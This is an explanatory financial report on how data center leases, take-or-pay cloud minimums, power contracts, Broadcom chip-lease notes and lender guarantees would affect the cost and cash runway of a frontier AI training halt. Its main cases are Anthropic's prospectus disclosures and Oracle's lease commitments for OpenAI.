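# Data center leases, power contracts and debt under a halt to frontier AI training

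## What a training halt stops and what it leaves owing

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at any given time. Training one takes weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialized chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies best known for training them, rent most of their computing from other firms under contracts that run for years. The parties to other contracts, for buildings, electricity and borrowed money, are counting on that rent.

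A training halt is a stop to the training of new frontier models, whether a company chooses it or a government orders it. Existing models may go on answering users in the meantime. That work is called inference, and it earns an AI company its revenue. The idea of a halt has supporters inside the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could together slow or pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. The purpose, in the company's words as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, was to let "societal structures and alignment research" catch up with the technology. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend.)

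An AI company that halts training still owes much of what it pays for computing. These payments are fixed obligations, meaning the company owes them under signed contracts regardless of what it uses or earns. How much they add to the cost of a halt is not obvious, and depends on who has promised what to whom.

### The chain of promises

A training campus costs more than most AI companies can borrow in their own names. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a 200-megawatt campus, which draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the substations and grid connections another $0.4 billion, and the chips, servers and networking about $5.6 billion. As of March 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating. They got their capacity through much bigger companies, in effect "renting their balance sheet strength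 and creditworthiness."

The AI company pays a cloud provider, usually a hyperscaler (a giant data center operator such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle), though it may be a smaller specialist, or neocloud, such as CoreWeave. The cloud provider pays Nvidia or another supplier for chips. It owns some of its buildings and rents others from a landlord, typically a property developer or an infrastructure fund. The landlord has borrowed the construction money from banks, insurers, pension funds or private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system.

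Power contracts add another set of creditors. Developers can sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a generator's electricity on set terms, or pay a power company to build a plant that serves only the data center. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* notes that because either route adds counterparties, lenders now look more closely at the credit of suppliers, contractors and customers.

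A landlord commonly sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a company created to own one set of assets and borrow against them, apart from its sponsor's balance sheet. Lenders to the vehicle look mainly at its projected cash flow, as Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom* explains, and that cash flow is the rent. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) says lenders ask "who is paying the rent, and how reliable is that cash flow?" The loan is also often non-recourse. If the tenant misses payments, the lender can take the security in the contract but generally cannot pursue the sponsor for the rest, according to Nordqvist's *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* (2026).

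Lenders therefore want long leases from rich tenants. Ares, an asset manager, leases its data centers to hyperscalers for 12 to 15 years with no termination rights, and Blue Owl's leases generally run 15 to 20 years, according to Reuters reporting summarized in EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). Many are triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the value of the buildings and power equipment, so a fairly small loss of rent can leave the borrower unable to make its full loan payments.

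A financially weaker tenant needs a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to pay if the tenant or borrower does not. Cloud and chip companies now sell backstops, which The Information likens to insurance on the AI lab's rent. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* describes one case. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, issued high-yield bonds to build a data center. Fluidstack, a neocloud, agreed to lease it, and Google gave a conditional backstop for the lease.

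In June 2026, the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone raised $35 billion through a special-purpose vehicle to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. If the payments stop, the vehicle can sell the chips, and if they fetch less than the outstanding debt, their maker, Broadcom, has promised to cover the shortfall. The finance scholar Stefan Hepp, who describes the deal in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, argues that this guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because Broadcom's own credit depends on building AI chips. An industry-wide halt could well create those conditions, but a halt by Anthropic alone probably would not, since Broadcom could keep selling chips to other companies.

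Many deals that look separate also depend on the same few tenants. Van Nieuwerburgh and a co-author, Zijin Su, modeled a slump in AI productivity, then ran the model again without the spillovers from missed payments between key firms. Losses were roughly 30 percent lower in the second run, Nordqvist reports. The model shows how losses could spread but not how likely they are, and a productivity slump is not a halt, but missed payments in a halt would spread through the same contracts. Lenders can suffer even if no one defaults. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, argues that if the tech giants merely cut their spending plans, investors could mark down several investments at once and lenders could refuse to refinance. Even if a company halted training and paid every bill on time, its landlords might be unable to roll over their loans.

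### The main kinds of fixed obligation

These contracts differ in who pays and in what a halt leaves standing.

| Contract | Who pays whom | What remains due if training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Data center lease | Tenant pays landlord | Rent until the term ends |
| Lease not yet commenced | Tenant pays landlord, once the building or chips change hands | Nothing at first, then full rent from the handover |
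| Take-or-pay contract | AI company pays cloud provider | A minimum quantity, whether or not the buyer takes it |
| Power purchase agreement | Data center developer or cloud provider pays generator | The agreed price for the contracted electricity, which the buyer may be able to resell |
| Minimum bill | Data center pays utility | A set share of the reserved capacity, even at zero use |
| Residual value guarantee | Guarantor pays the asset's owner or lenders | Any shortfall if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends |

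Leases on data centers that have not yet opened are easy to overlook because they cost nothing on the day a halt begins. S&P Global Ratings counted about $675 billion of such leases across the hyperscalers, a figure Chicago Booth cites as a reason not to judge the industry by its reported debt. Some of those buildings would open during a halt, and the rent would start then.

Loan agreements also contain covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum ratio of income to debt payments. A breach gives the lender rights, which may include demanding early repayment. Under a cross-default clause, default on one debt counts as default on another, so a borrower that defaults on one loan can end up in default with all its lenders.

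Contracts may also give a party a way out. A termination for convenience clause lets a buyer end the contract without any fault by the supplier, provided the buyer pays defined costs. A force majeure clause excuses or delays performance after listed events beyond a party's control. Whether a government order to stop training would count depends on the clause's wording, and courts have had to settle such questions in other industries.

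### Three halts, chosen or ordered

"Pause" covers at least three different events, and they do very different things to revenue.

If one company halts training while its rivals continue, its models start to fall behind theirs, and customers could leave quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from the company's prospectus, that many of Anthropic's customer contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. One advantage of halting alone is that rivals still want chips, so the company may be able to pass on some of its idle capacity if its contracts allow it.

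In a joint halt, all frontier companies stop training and keep serving their existing models. Customers have less reason to leave, because no frontier rival pulls ahead, but they might still drift to developers outside the agreement. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model whose performance approached that of the leading American systems. It is also much harder to find a use for idle capacity in a joint halt, since every training cluster falls idle at the same time. Some of it could be used for inference, but not all of it is well located for that. Developers often build training campuses far from cities, where power is cheap, while services that must answer quickly work better near their users. Distance matters for a voice assistant, but only slightly for a coding agent that works for an hour before it replies.

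A full shutdown stops serving as well as training. Revenue falls to nothing or close to it, and the rent stays where it was.

Any of the three could be voluntary or ordered. Anthropic's first safety policy contemplated a voluntary halt. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the policy's history, quotes the policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities outpaced the safeguards. In the policy, Anthropic also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. By October 2026 this reservation had become central. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as accepting a slowdown only if it applied across the industry.

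Governments have begun to intervene. The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on June 9, 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Such an order can limit the use of a finished model without affecting training. In July, members of Congress proposed giving the government authority to shut down the most powerful models. That same month, New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year, which delays new buildings but leaves existing clusters running. A government-ordered halt differs from a voluntary one mostly in how a company might get out of its contracts. A company under an order can at least argue that an event beyond its control kept it from using what it rented, while a company that simply chose to stop cannot.

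### What a halt adds to the bill

Suppose an AI company has rented a cluster for five years on take-or-pay terms. It owes the same rent if it trains on the cluster every day or leaves it dark. The halt did not cause that payment, so the payment is no part of what the halt costs. What the halt does cost is:

*added cost = revenue lost − spending avoided + costs of default or renegotiation*

In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for serving its customers. A training halt would not necessarily save most of the $9.7 billion, or waste it. Some of that computing supports research other than frontier training. Anthropic has also committed to spend as much as $750 billion on cloud computing and leased chips, and it owes much of the cloud portion whether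 or not it uses the computing. Where contracts already fix the spending, a halt frees chips but saves no money. It saves only uncommitted spending, such as short-term rentals or electricity billed by use.

Lost revenue should be measured against what the company would have earned without the halt, which for a fast-growing company may be far above last year's revenue. These companies sign contracts sized for a larger business than the one they have. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

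If the fixed payments drop out of the added cost, it may seem that they hardly matter. They matter because they decide whether the payer runs out of cash. The time it has is its runway:

*runway = cash ÷ (fixed payments + other costs − revenue during the halt)*

The formula applies when the sum in brackets is positive. Otherwise the company covers its costs and can wait as long as it likes.

A toy example shows how the two measures can differ. A company has yearly revenue of 10, fixed payments of 7, other costs of 2, and cash of 4. A halt cuts its revenue to 6 and its other costs to 1.

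| Per year | Without the halt | During the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 6 |
| Fixed payments | 7 | 7 |
| Other costs | 2 | 1 |
| Balance | +1 | −2 |

The company loses 4 a year in revenue and avoids 1 in spending, so it is 3 a year worse off. Its shortfall is 2 a year, so its cash of 4 lasts two years.

If the fixed payments were 4 and nothing else changed, the added cost would still be 3 a year, since the company would still lose 4 and save 1. But it would now take in 6 and pay out 5, so it would never run out of money. The size of the fixed payments affects how long the company can sustain the halt, but not the halt's added cost.

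A lease that has not yet commenced can shorten the runway further. If fixed payments are again 7 and such a lease raises them to 9 after a year, the company burns 2 in the first year and then 4 a year, so its cash runs out after eighteen months. In a full shutdown, with no revenue and other costs of 1, the shortfall is 8 a year and the cash lasts six months.

When the runway ends, the last term of the added-cost formula, which was zero until then in this example, stops being zero. The company must borrow on bad terms, renegotiate, default or go back to training. Default in this industry is unlikely to be simple. Quinn Emanuel, a litigation firm, warns that layered financing with many vehicles and conditional guarantees can "transform ordinary financial distress into multifaceted legal disputes." Fixed obligations can therefore raise the cost of a halt by making default more likely. Neither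 formula includes the cost of chips losing value with age, which happens whether or not anyone trains on them.

How long a company's money lasts in a halt depends on how much falls due each year and how much of that its remaining revenue can cover. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading, and $750 billion of commitments. Those commitments fall due over many years, and the company keeps earning revenue from serving its models, so its runway can't be estimated from the total without a schedule of payments.

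## Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public, and had to disclose what it owed and roughly when. It amended the prospectus several times in November. The November 10 amendment listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company expected to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. It owed $70.7 billion in the first twelve months, starting in October 2026.

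| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

These averages assume that the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, and they don't show any peaks within each period. Still, payments clearly rise after the first year. In a two-year halt starting in late 2026, they would probably be much larger in the second year than in the first.

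In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue the computing will bring in. He said it therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. A training halt could easily push growth below that. Anthropic signed most of these contracts after he spoke.

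### Why the published totals differ

Reports on the same prospectus have put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The October version left the total blank, so journalists calculated their own. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the figures measure different layers of the same commitments.

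The lowest total, Kahn's $475 billion, covers cloud computing. Four suppliers account for $389.9 billion of it, which equals the sum of the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as they stood in October, and the maximum that Anthropic might pay SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX. Kahn's larger total of up to $750 billion also includes chip leases. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a figure between the two. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed contracts and reaches $671.5 billion for Anthropic, counting every "up to" amount in full.

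The October prospectus reported that, at June 30, 2026, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, up from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, and about $321.4 billion of leases not yet commenced, up from $50.2 billion. New and amended agreements after June 30 added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. The three figures sum to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns against simply adding them because the filing's measures overlap. The November 2 amendment gave the figure that the prospectus had left blank, $895.4 billion, and the November 10 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion.

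The latest total doesn't show what Anthropic would have to pay in a halt, which depends on the terms of each contract. The total may be too low because the company's commitments table leaves out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs, Google-designed AI chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Those payments depend on the amount, location and price of the capacity delivered. The total may also be too high because Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of its $671.5 billion total as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

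### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic has promised its three biggest cloud providers minimum spending "regardless of actual usage," according to the prospectus (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). SpaceXAI's agreements are much looser.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
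| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above for Microsoft, or for any tranche it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Google's minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose by nearly $7 billion within a week. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) calculates that the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if each is spread evenly over its contract.

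The Google and Amazon contracts include a true-up, which means that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. Amazon's minimum averages about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic halted training and needed only $7 billion of Amazon's computing in a year, it would still owe about $4 billion more, assuming the contract measures the minimum year by year.

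Under the true-up, Anthropic also pays nothing extra for the computing it uses up to the minimum. In a halt, it would make sense for Anthropic to move as much inference as possible onto these three clouds and cancel what it could elsewhere. Anthropic already runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so the move looks feasible, though it would take time.

Neither a decision to stop training nor a government order to stop is grounds for ending these contracts. Anthropic could cancel tranches that Microsoft had not yet delivered, but not those already running. This exception might help a little, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned.

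The suppliers could agree to wait for their money, and the largest could afford to. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's revenue. The Google contract equals about 4 percent of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, while the figure is about 2 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon. Amazon also values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic owes it. If Amazon drove Anthropic into default to collect a few billion dollars for unused computing, it could lose far more on its shares and notes. Amazon therefore has a good reason to renegotiate, but no obligation to do so.

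Smaller suppliers are much less able to let Anthropic skip a year of payments. Akamai's contract is worth about $11.6 billion over seven years, or 39 percent of the company's revenue each year. At Nscale, a neocloud, the contract's yearly value is about 23 times the company's revenue. A firm that depends so heavily on one customer could hardly pay its own bills without that money.

### Computing that Anthropic could drop

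Anthropic's biggest opportunity to cut spending is in its SpaceXAI agreements, under which it rents Nvidia-based capacity. Zinner reports that the cost will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. The first non-cancelable periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice.

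If a halt began in the summer of 2027, Anthropic could give notice at once, pay roughly another $9 billion, and save about $37 billion a year after that. SpaceX would lose the revenue but still have the chips and whatever costs come with them. The loss would hurt, since by Cape Fear Advisors' comparison the contract is worth the equivalent of 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue each year. In a joint halt, SpaceX would also struggle to find another tenant.

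Anthropic also rents computing for short periods, which its prospectus describes as costing "significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity. It spent $5.0 billion on these short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. That spending was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Another $2.0 billion of the third quarter's costs, for matching employees' donations, involved no cash. Some of the short-term computing may be SpaceXAI's, in which case the two possible savings overlap.

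How much computing Anthropic could drop also depends on how much of it goes to research, and the reports conflict on that share. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, on top of a $2.4 billion cost of revenue. But Global Data Center Hub puts all computing and infrastructure expense in the same six months at $8.9 billion, or 55 percent of revenue, and Zinner gives the same percentage. Research computing can't have cost more than all computing, so the $9.7 billion was most likely the whole research and development budget, including salaries.

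Subtracting $2.4 billion from $8.9 billion leaves $6.5 billion, or about 73 percent, for research and any other computing outside the cost of revenue. This is a rough estimate. The research share would be higher if cost of revenue includes items besides computing, as it usually does, and lower if Anthropic books the computing for free users elsewhere. Some research, including safety work and experiments on existing models, would continue during a training halt.

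By the third quarter the computing bill had grown to $9.9 billion. If research still took about 73 percent, it used roughly $7 billion of computing a quarter, and a halt would idle a large part of that. Short-term rentals made up $5.0 billion of the bill, more than half, so in a halt at that time Anthropic could have saved a good deal by letting them lapse and moving their work to capacity it had to pay for anyway. These savings shrink as computing from the multi-year contracts arrives and replaces the short-term rentals, so a halt in 2028 would save Anthropic less in this way than one in 2026.

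### Broadcom's chips and the notes that pay for them

Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly, mostly through Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google. The Reuters report *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, carried by KSL, puts the main lease at $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of that, about a third.

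The financing is unusual because no cash reaches Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreement, which took effect on March 31, 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for the chips, and Anthropic can cover it by issuing Broadcom a note, in effect an IOU, instead of paying cash. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, which is added to the principal every quarter. The rate is 13 percent on notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. A $1 billion note left unpaid for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion at 9 percent and $1.47 billion at 13 percent.

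A Breach Period presumably begins when Anthropic breaks a term of its agreements with Broadcom. If so, leaving chips idle would not by itself start one, and Anthropic could halt training and keep issuing notes at 9 percent as long as it met the other terms.

In a halt, the notes would then let Anthropic put off up to $42 billion of rent while its revenue was weak, but would leave it with a larger debt later. That debt could also become harder to settle. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, but if a halt had cut the share price, Broadcom might well prefer to wait to be paid in cash.

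Anthropic could lose this cushion, however, if it defaulted during a long halt. It warns in the prospectus, KSL reports, that if it missed payments or broke certain other terms, much of its remaining rent could fall due at once, and it might not be allowed to pay with notes. Anthropic has already placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

Other investors put up most of the money for the chips themselves. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt in the June 2026 vehicle, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A second, larger vehicle followed on October 26, described in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the chips if the borrower fails. Blackstone is providing the committed second-lien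 money, which is repaid only after the first-lien debt. Broadcom has given residual value support equal to the first-lien portion, so the second-lien lenders would lose money first if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for too little to cover the debt.

These guarantees protect the lenders but do not reduce Anthropic's rent. They concentrate the risk in Broadcom, which could have to cover the debts of two vehicles while holding up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes. Broadcom also expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027. It would have strong reasons to keep Anthropic out of default, and perhaps equally strong reasons to want it to resume training.

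### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Other companies own nearly everything it uses. Its newer approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, is to lease chips and place them in dedicated buildings that others run for it. The prospectus gives the strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." (Accelerators are AI chips.)

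This order of events could make a halt cheaper. By Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, chips, servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus, and the building and its power equipment make up the rest. Anthropic could avoid the larger share if a halt came after it had leased a building but before it had ordered the chips. It would still owe rent on the empty building and might also owe payments for power, since some of its power arrangements run for 20 years, compared with five for the Broadcom leases.

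Anthropic has not started paying rent on many of these buildings. The leases it had signed but not started at June 30 begin between 2026 and 2028. TeraWulf, for example, has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for twenty years, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028. A halt in early 2027 would come before Anthropic owed the full rent.

Landlords and lenders accepted these deals when Anthropic was a much smaller company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* links nearly $50 billion of debt to the first TPU leases and five data centers from Fluidstack. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. They relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. According to the prospectus, some cloud providers and chip partners have supported the build-out with capital or credit.

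Google, for example, has conditionally backstopped Fluidstack's lease from TeraWulf. If it backed the Kentucky rent in the same way, a halt would not necessarily endanger TeraWulf's loans even if Anthropic stopped paying, because Google would pay instead once the conditions were met. Google would then presumably want the money back from Anthropic. As Anthropic's supplier and shareholder as well as its guarantor, Google could choose whether to give Anthropic more time to repay that money, to pay its computing bills, or to produce a return on Google's shares.

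### Supplier money that depends on targets

Google and Amazon have each offered Anthropic more financing, but on conditions that a halt might cause it to miss.

Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Anthropic had drawn none of it by June 30. Access depends partly on whether Anthropic meets targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, and partly on conditions under certain computing agreements with third parties. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, but Google can defer the funding tied to them if revenue falls short. Google also has an option to buy Anthropic shares when the company goes public, and using it would shrink the $20 billion by as much as half.

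Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long a halt would have to last before Anthropic missed one. Because the test looks back over twelve months, a short halt may do little harm. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. If quarterly revenue had then stayed flat, the twelve-month total would still have risen until the middle of 2027, when it would have reached about $68 billion. A long halt is more likely to make Anthropic miss a target, especially if the targets rise from year to year, and Anthropic might then lose access to Google's money just as its own ran low. The condition about third-party computing agreements could matter sooner if Anthropic tried to save money by shrinking those agreements.

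Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in financing, in steps of $5 billion tied to milestones for computing capacity. It isn't clear which company has to meet them. Zinner describes the milestones as Anthropic's to meet, while Cape Fear Advisors writes that the facility opens as Amazon meets its own delivery milestones. If they depend on Amazon's deliveries, a halt would not by itself block the money, since Amazon could keep delivering capacity that Anthropic didn't need. But if Anthropic tried to save money in a halt by asking Amazon to slow its deliveries, it would then delay the financing. The facility expires thirty months after Anthropic's public listing.

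Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When the loans mature, Amazon can take repayment by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. In a halt, that would reduce Anthropic's income from a major partner.

### Revenue, cash and customers who can leave

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the first year of the schedule. From late 2027 the commitments average about $117 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by more than 70 percent to match them, before the company paid any staff. That would not be difficult if Anthropic kept growing as it did in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47 percent in three months, but it would be if a halt stopped that growth.

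Anthropic has a large reserve and could miss its growth targets for some time and still make its payments. On September 30 it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. The company went public two days later at $83 a share.

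Anthropic's income is less certain than the payments it owes. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Kahn reports that the company has been trying to move these customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimums by offering lower prices. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to only 15 percent of the payments due in the first year of the schedule.

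Customers have so far mostly increased their spending. The prospectus puts net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. Their contracts would let them cut back just as quickly, so if Anthropic halted alone, it could lose revenue within weeks while still owing Google, Amazon and Microsoft the same minimums.

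### What the prospectus says about pausing

Anthropic's November 2 amendment, which put its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, also gave investors some warning that its safety policy might soon affect its research. The amendment added a risk factor about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic must have in place as its models become more capable. According to Rijo, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," meaning that its models may soon speed up AI research enough to bring further safety rules into force. Meeting the definition does not itself require a halt, and Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as accepting a slowdown only if the whole industry joined in.

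Shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to resume training. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the founders' holding company has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Creditors could still put pressure on the company. Google and Amazon can bill Anthropic for the minimum whatever its board decides about training, and a default on the Broadcom lease could make much of the rent due early.

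## Oracle's leases for OpenAI and Meta's Hyperion data center

Lenders to a data center rely on its tenant's promise to pay rent. Oracle, a business software company that now also rents out AI computing on a very large scale, signs leases of 15 to 19 years and sells the computing on shorter contracts, mainly to OpenAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has promised only four years of rent on Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana for its own AI work. It added a residual value guarantee to win over investors.

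A halt could hurt Oracle if its customers stopped paying or left while Oracle still owed rent. Meta has no customer to lose at Hyperion, so the main question there is whether Meta could save money by leaving.

### OpenAI's $300 billion contract

In September 2025, Oracle announced that it had signed "four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three different customers" in one quarter, but it didn't name the customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That averages about $60 billion a year, though the first years will probably cost less because the sites open one at a time.

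EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports that Oracle had $664 billion of remaining performance obligations at the end of August 2026. These are sales under signed contracts that Oracle has not yet recorded as revenue. The OpenAI contract makes up about 45 percent of the total if it still stands at its original size. Oracle expected to record 13 percent of the total, or about $86 billion, over the following twelve months. Most of OpenAI's payments are therefore still to come, and a halt in 2027 would fall just as they were starting to grow.

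OpenAI probably can't end its contract with Oracle on 90 days' notice, the way Anthropic can with SpaceXAI. Accounting rules generally exclude a sale from remaining performance obligations if the customer can cancel it without a substantial penalty. If the contract also sets minimum payments, OpenAI would owe them during a halt no matter how few chips it used.

### Rent that outlasts the customer

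Oracle's leases not yet commenced have nearly tripled in a year.

| Date | Leases not yet commenced |
|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | about $100 billion |
| November 30, 2025 | $248 billion |
| May 31, 2026 | $260 billion |
| August 31, 2026 | $288 billion |

CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* compares the first two figures. CreditSights analysts called the November disclosure a "bombshell," according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The figure appeared in a filing the day after Oracle presented its quarterly results.

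TechRadar reports that the leases in the November 2025 filing had terms of 15 to 19 years. Oracle (2026) gives the same range in its annual report for the year to May 2026 and expects the leases to begin by the fiscal year ending in May 2029. If the latest $288 billion has similar terms and Oracle pays it in even installments, the rent will reach about $15 billion to $19 billion a year once all the buildings are open. The leases already running at the end of May 2026 cost much less, about $4.4 billion in the year to May 2027.

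Oracle tells investors that its lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts." If it rented a building for 15 years at $1 billion a year to serve a customer with a five-year contract, it would still owe $10 billion in rent when the contract ended. With a 19-year lease, it would owe $14 billion.

If every new lease were backed by only a five-year customer contract, between $190 billion and $210 billion of the $288 billion in rent would fall due after those contracts ended, with no customer yet committed to paying it. The real figure is probably lower, since some customers may have signed for longer and others will renew.

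While the contract runs, OpenAI's payments to Oracle average $60 billion a year, three to four times the yearly rent on all of Oracle's new leases together. Oracle needs much of the difference for chips, electricity and interest, but rent alone would not bankrupt it as long as OpenAI kept paying.

The timing of a halt therefore matters a good deal to Oracle. Suppose OpenAI's five-year contract at one site runs from 2028 to 2032. A twelve-month halt in 2029 would waste up to a fifth of the computing OpenAI had contracted for, but OpenAI would still owe Oracle for three more years and could use the site again when training resumed. If the halt came in 2032, OpenAI would be deciding whether to renew while its clusters stood idle. It could leave without breaching its contract, and Oracle would still owe ten to fourteen years of rent.

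Some of Oracle's electricity contracts may also continue after its customers leave. At the end of May, Oracle had $13.3 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, mostly for data center power, and more than half of that is due after May 2031.

### Microsoft's exit from an Oracle rental

Oracle has already lost one well-known customer, Microsoft, at the end of a contract. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had declined to renew an arrangement to rent AI computing from Oracle and had been switching off the capacity in recent months (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity*, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the hardware used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications.

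Microsoft had used the computing for conversational search in Bing, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use* (2026). Oracle did not disclose the value of the deal or the amount of computing involved, so it is hard to judge how much the loss matters. Oracle's shares fell nearly 3 percent that afternoon (Coglianese, 2026).

Microsoft waited for its multi-year contract with Oracle to end and then left, which gave Oracle no grounds to object. It left during a boom, when no halt to AI training was expected. OpenAI could do the same on a far larger scale.

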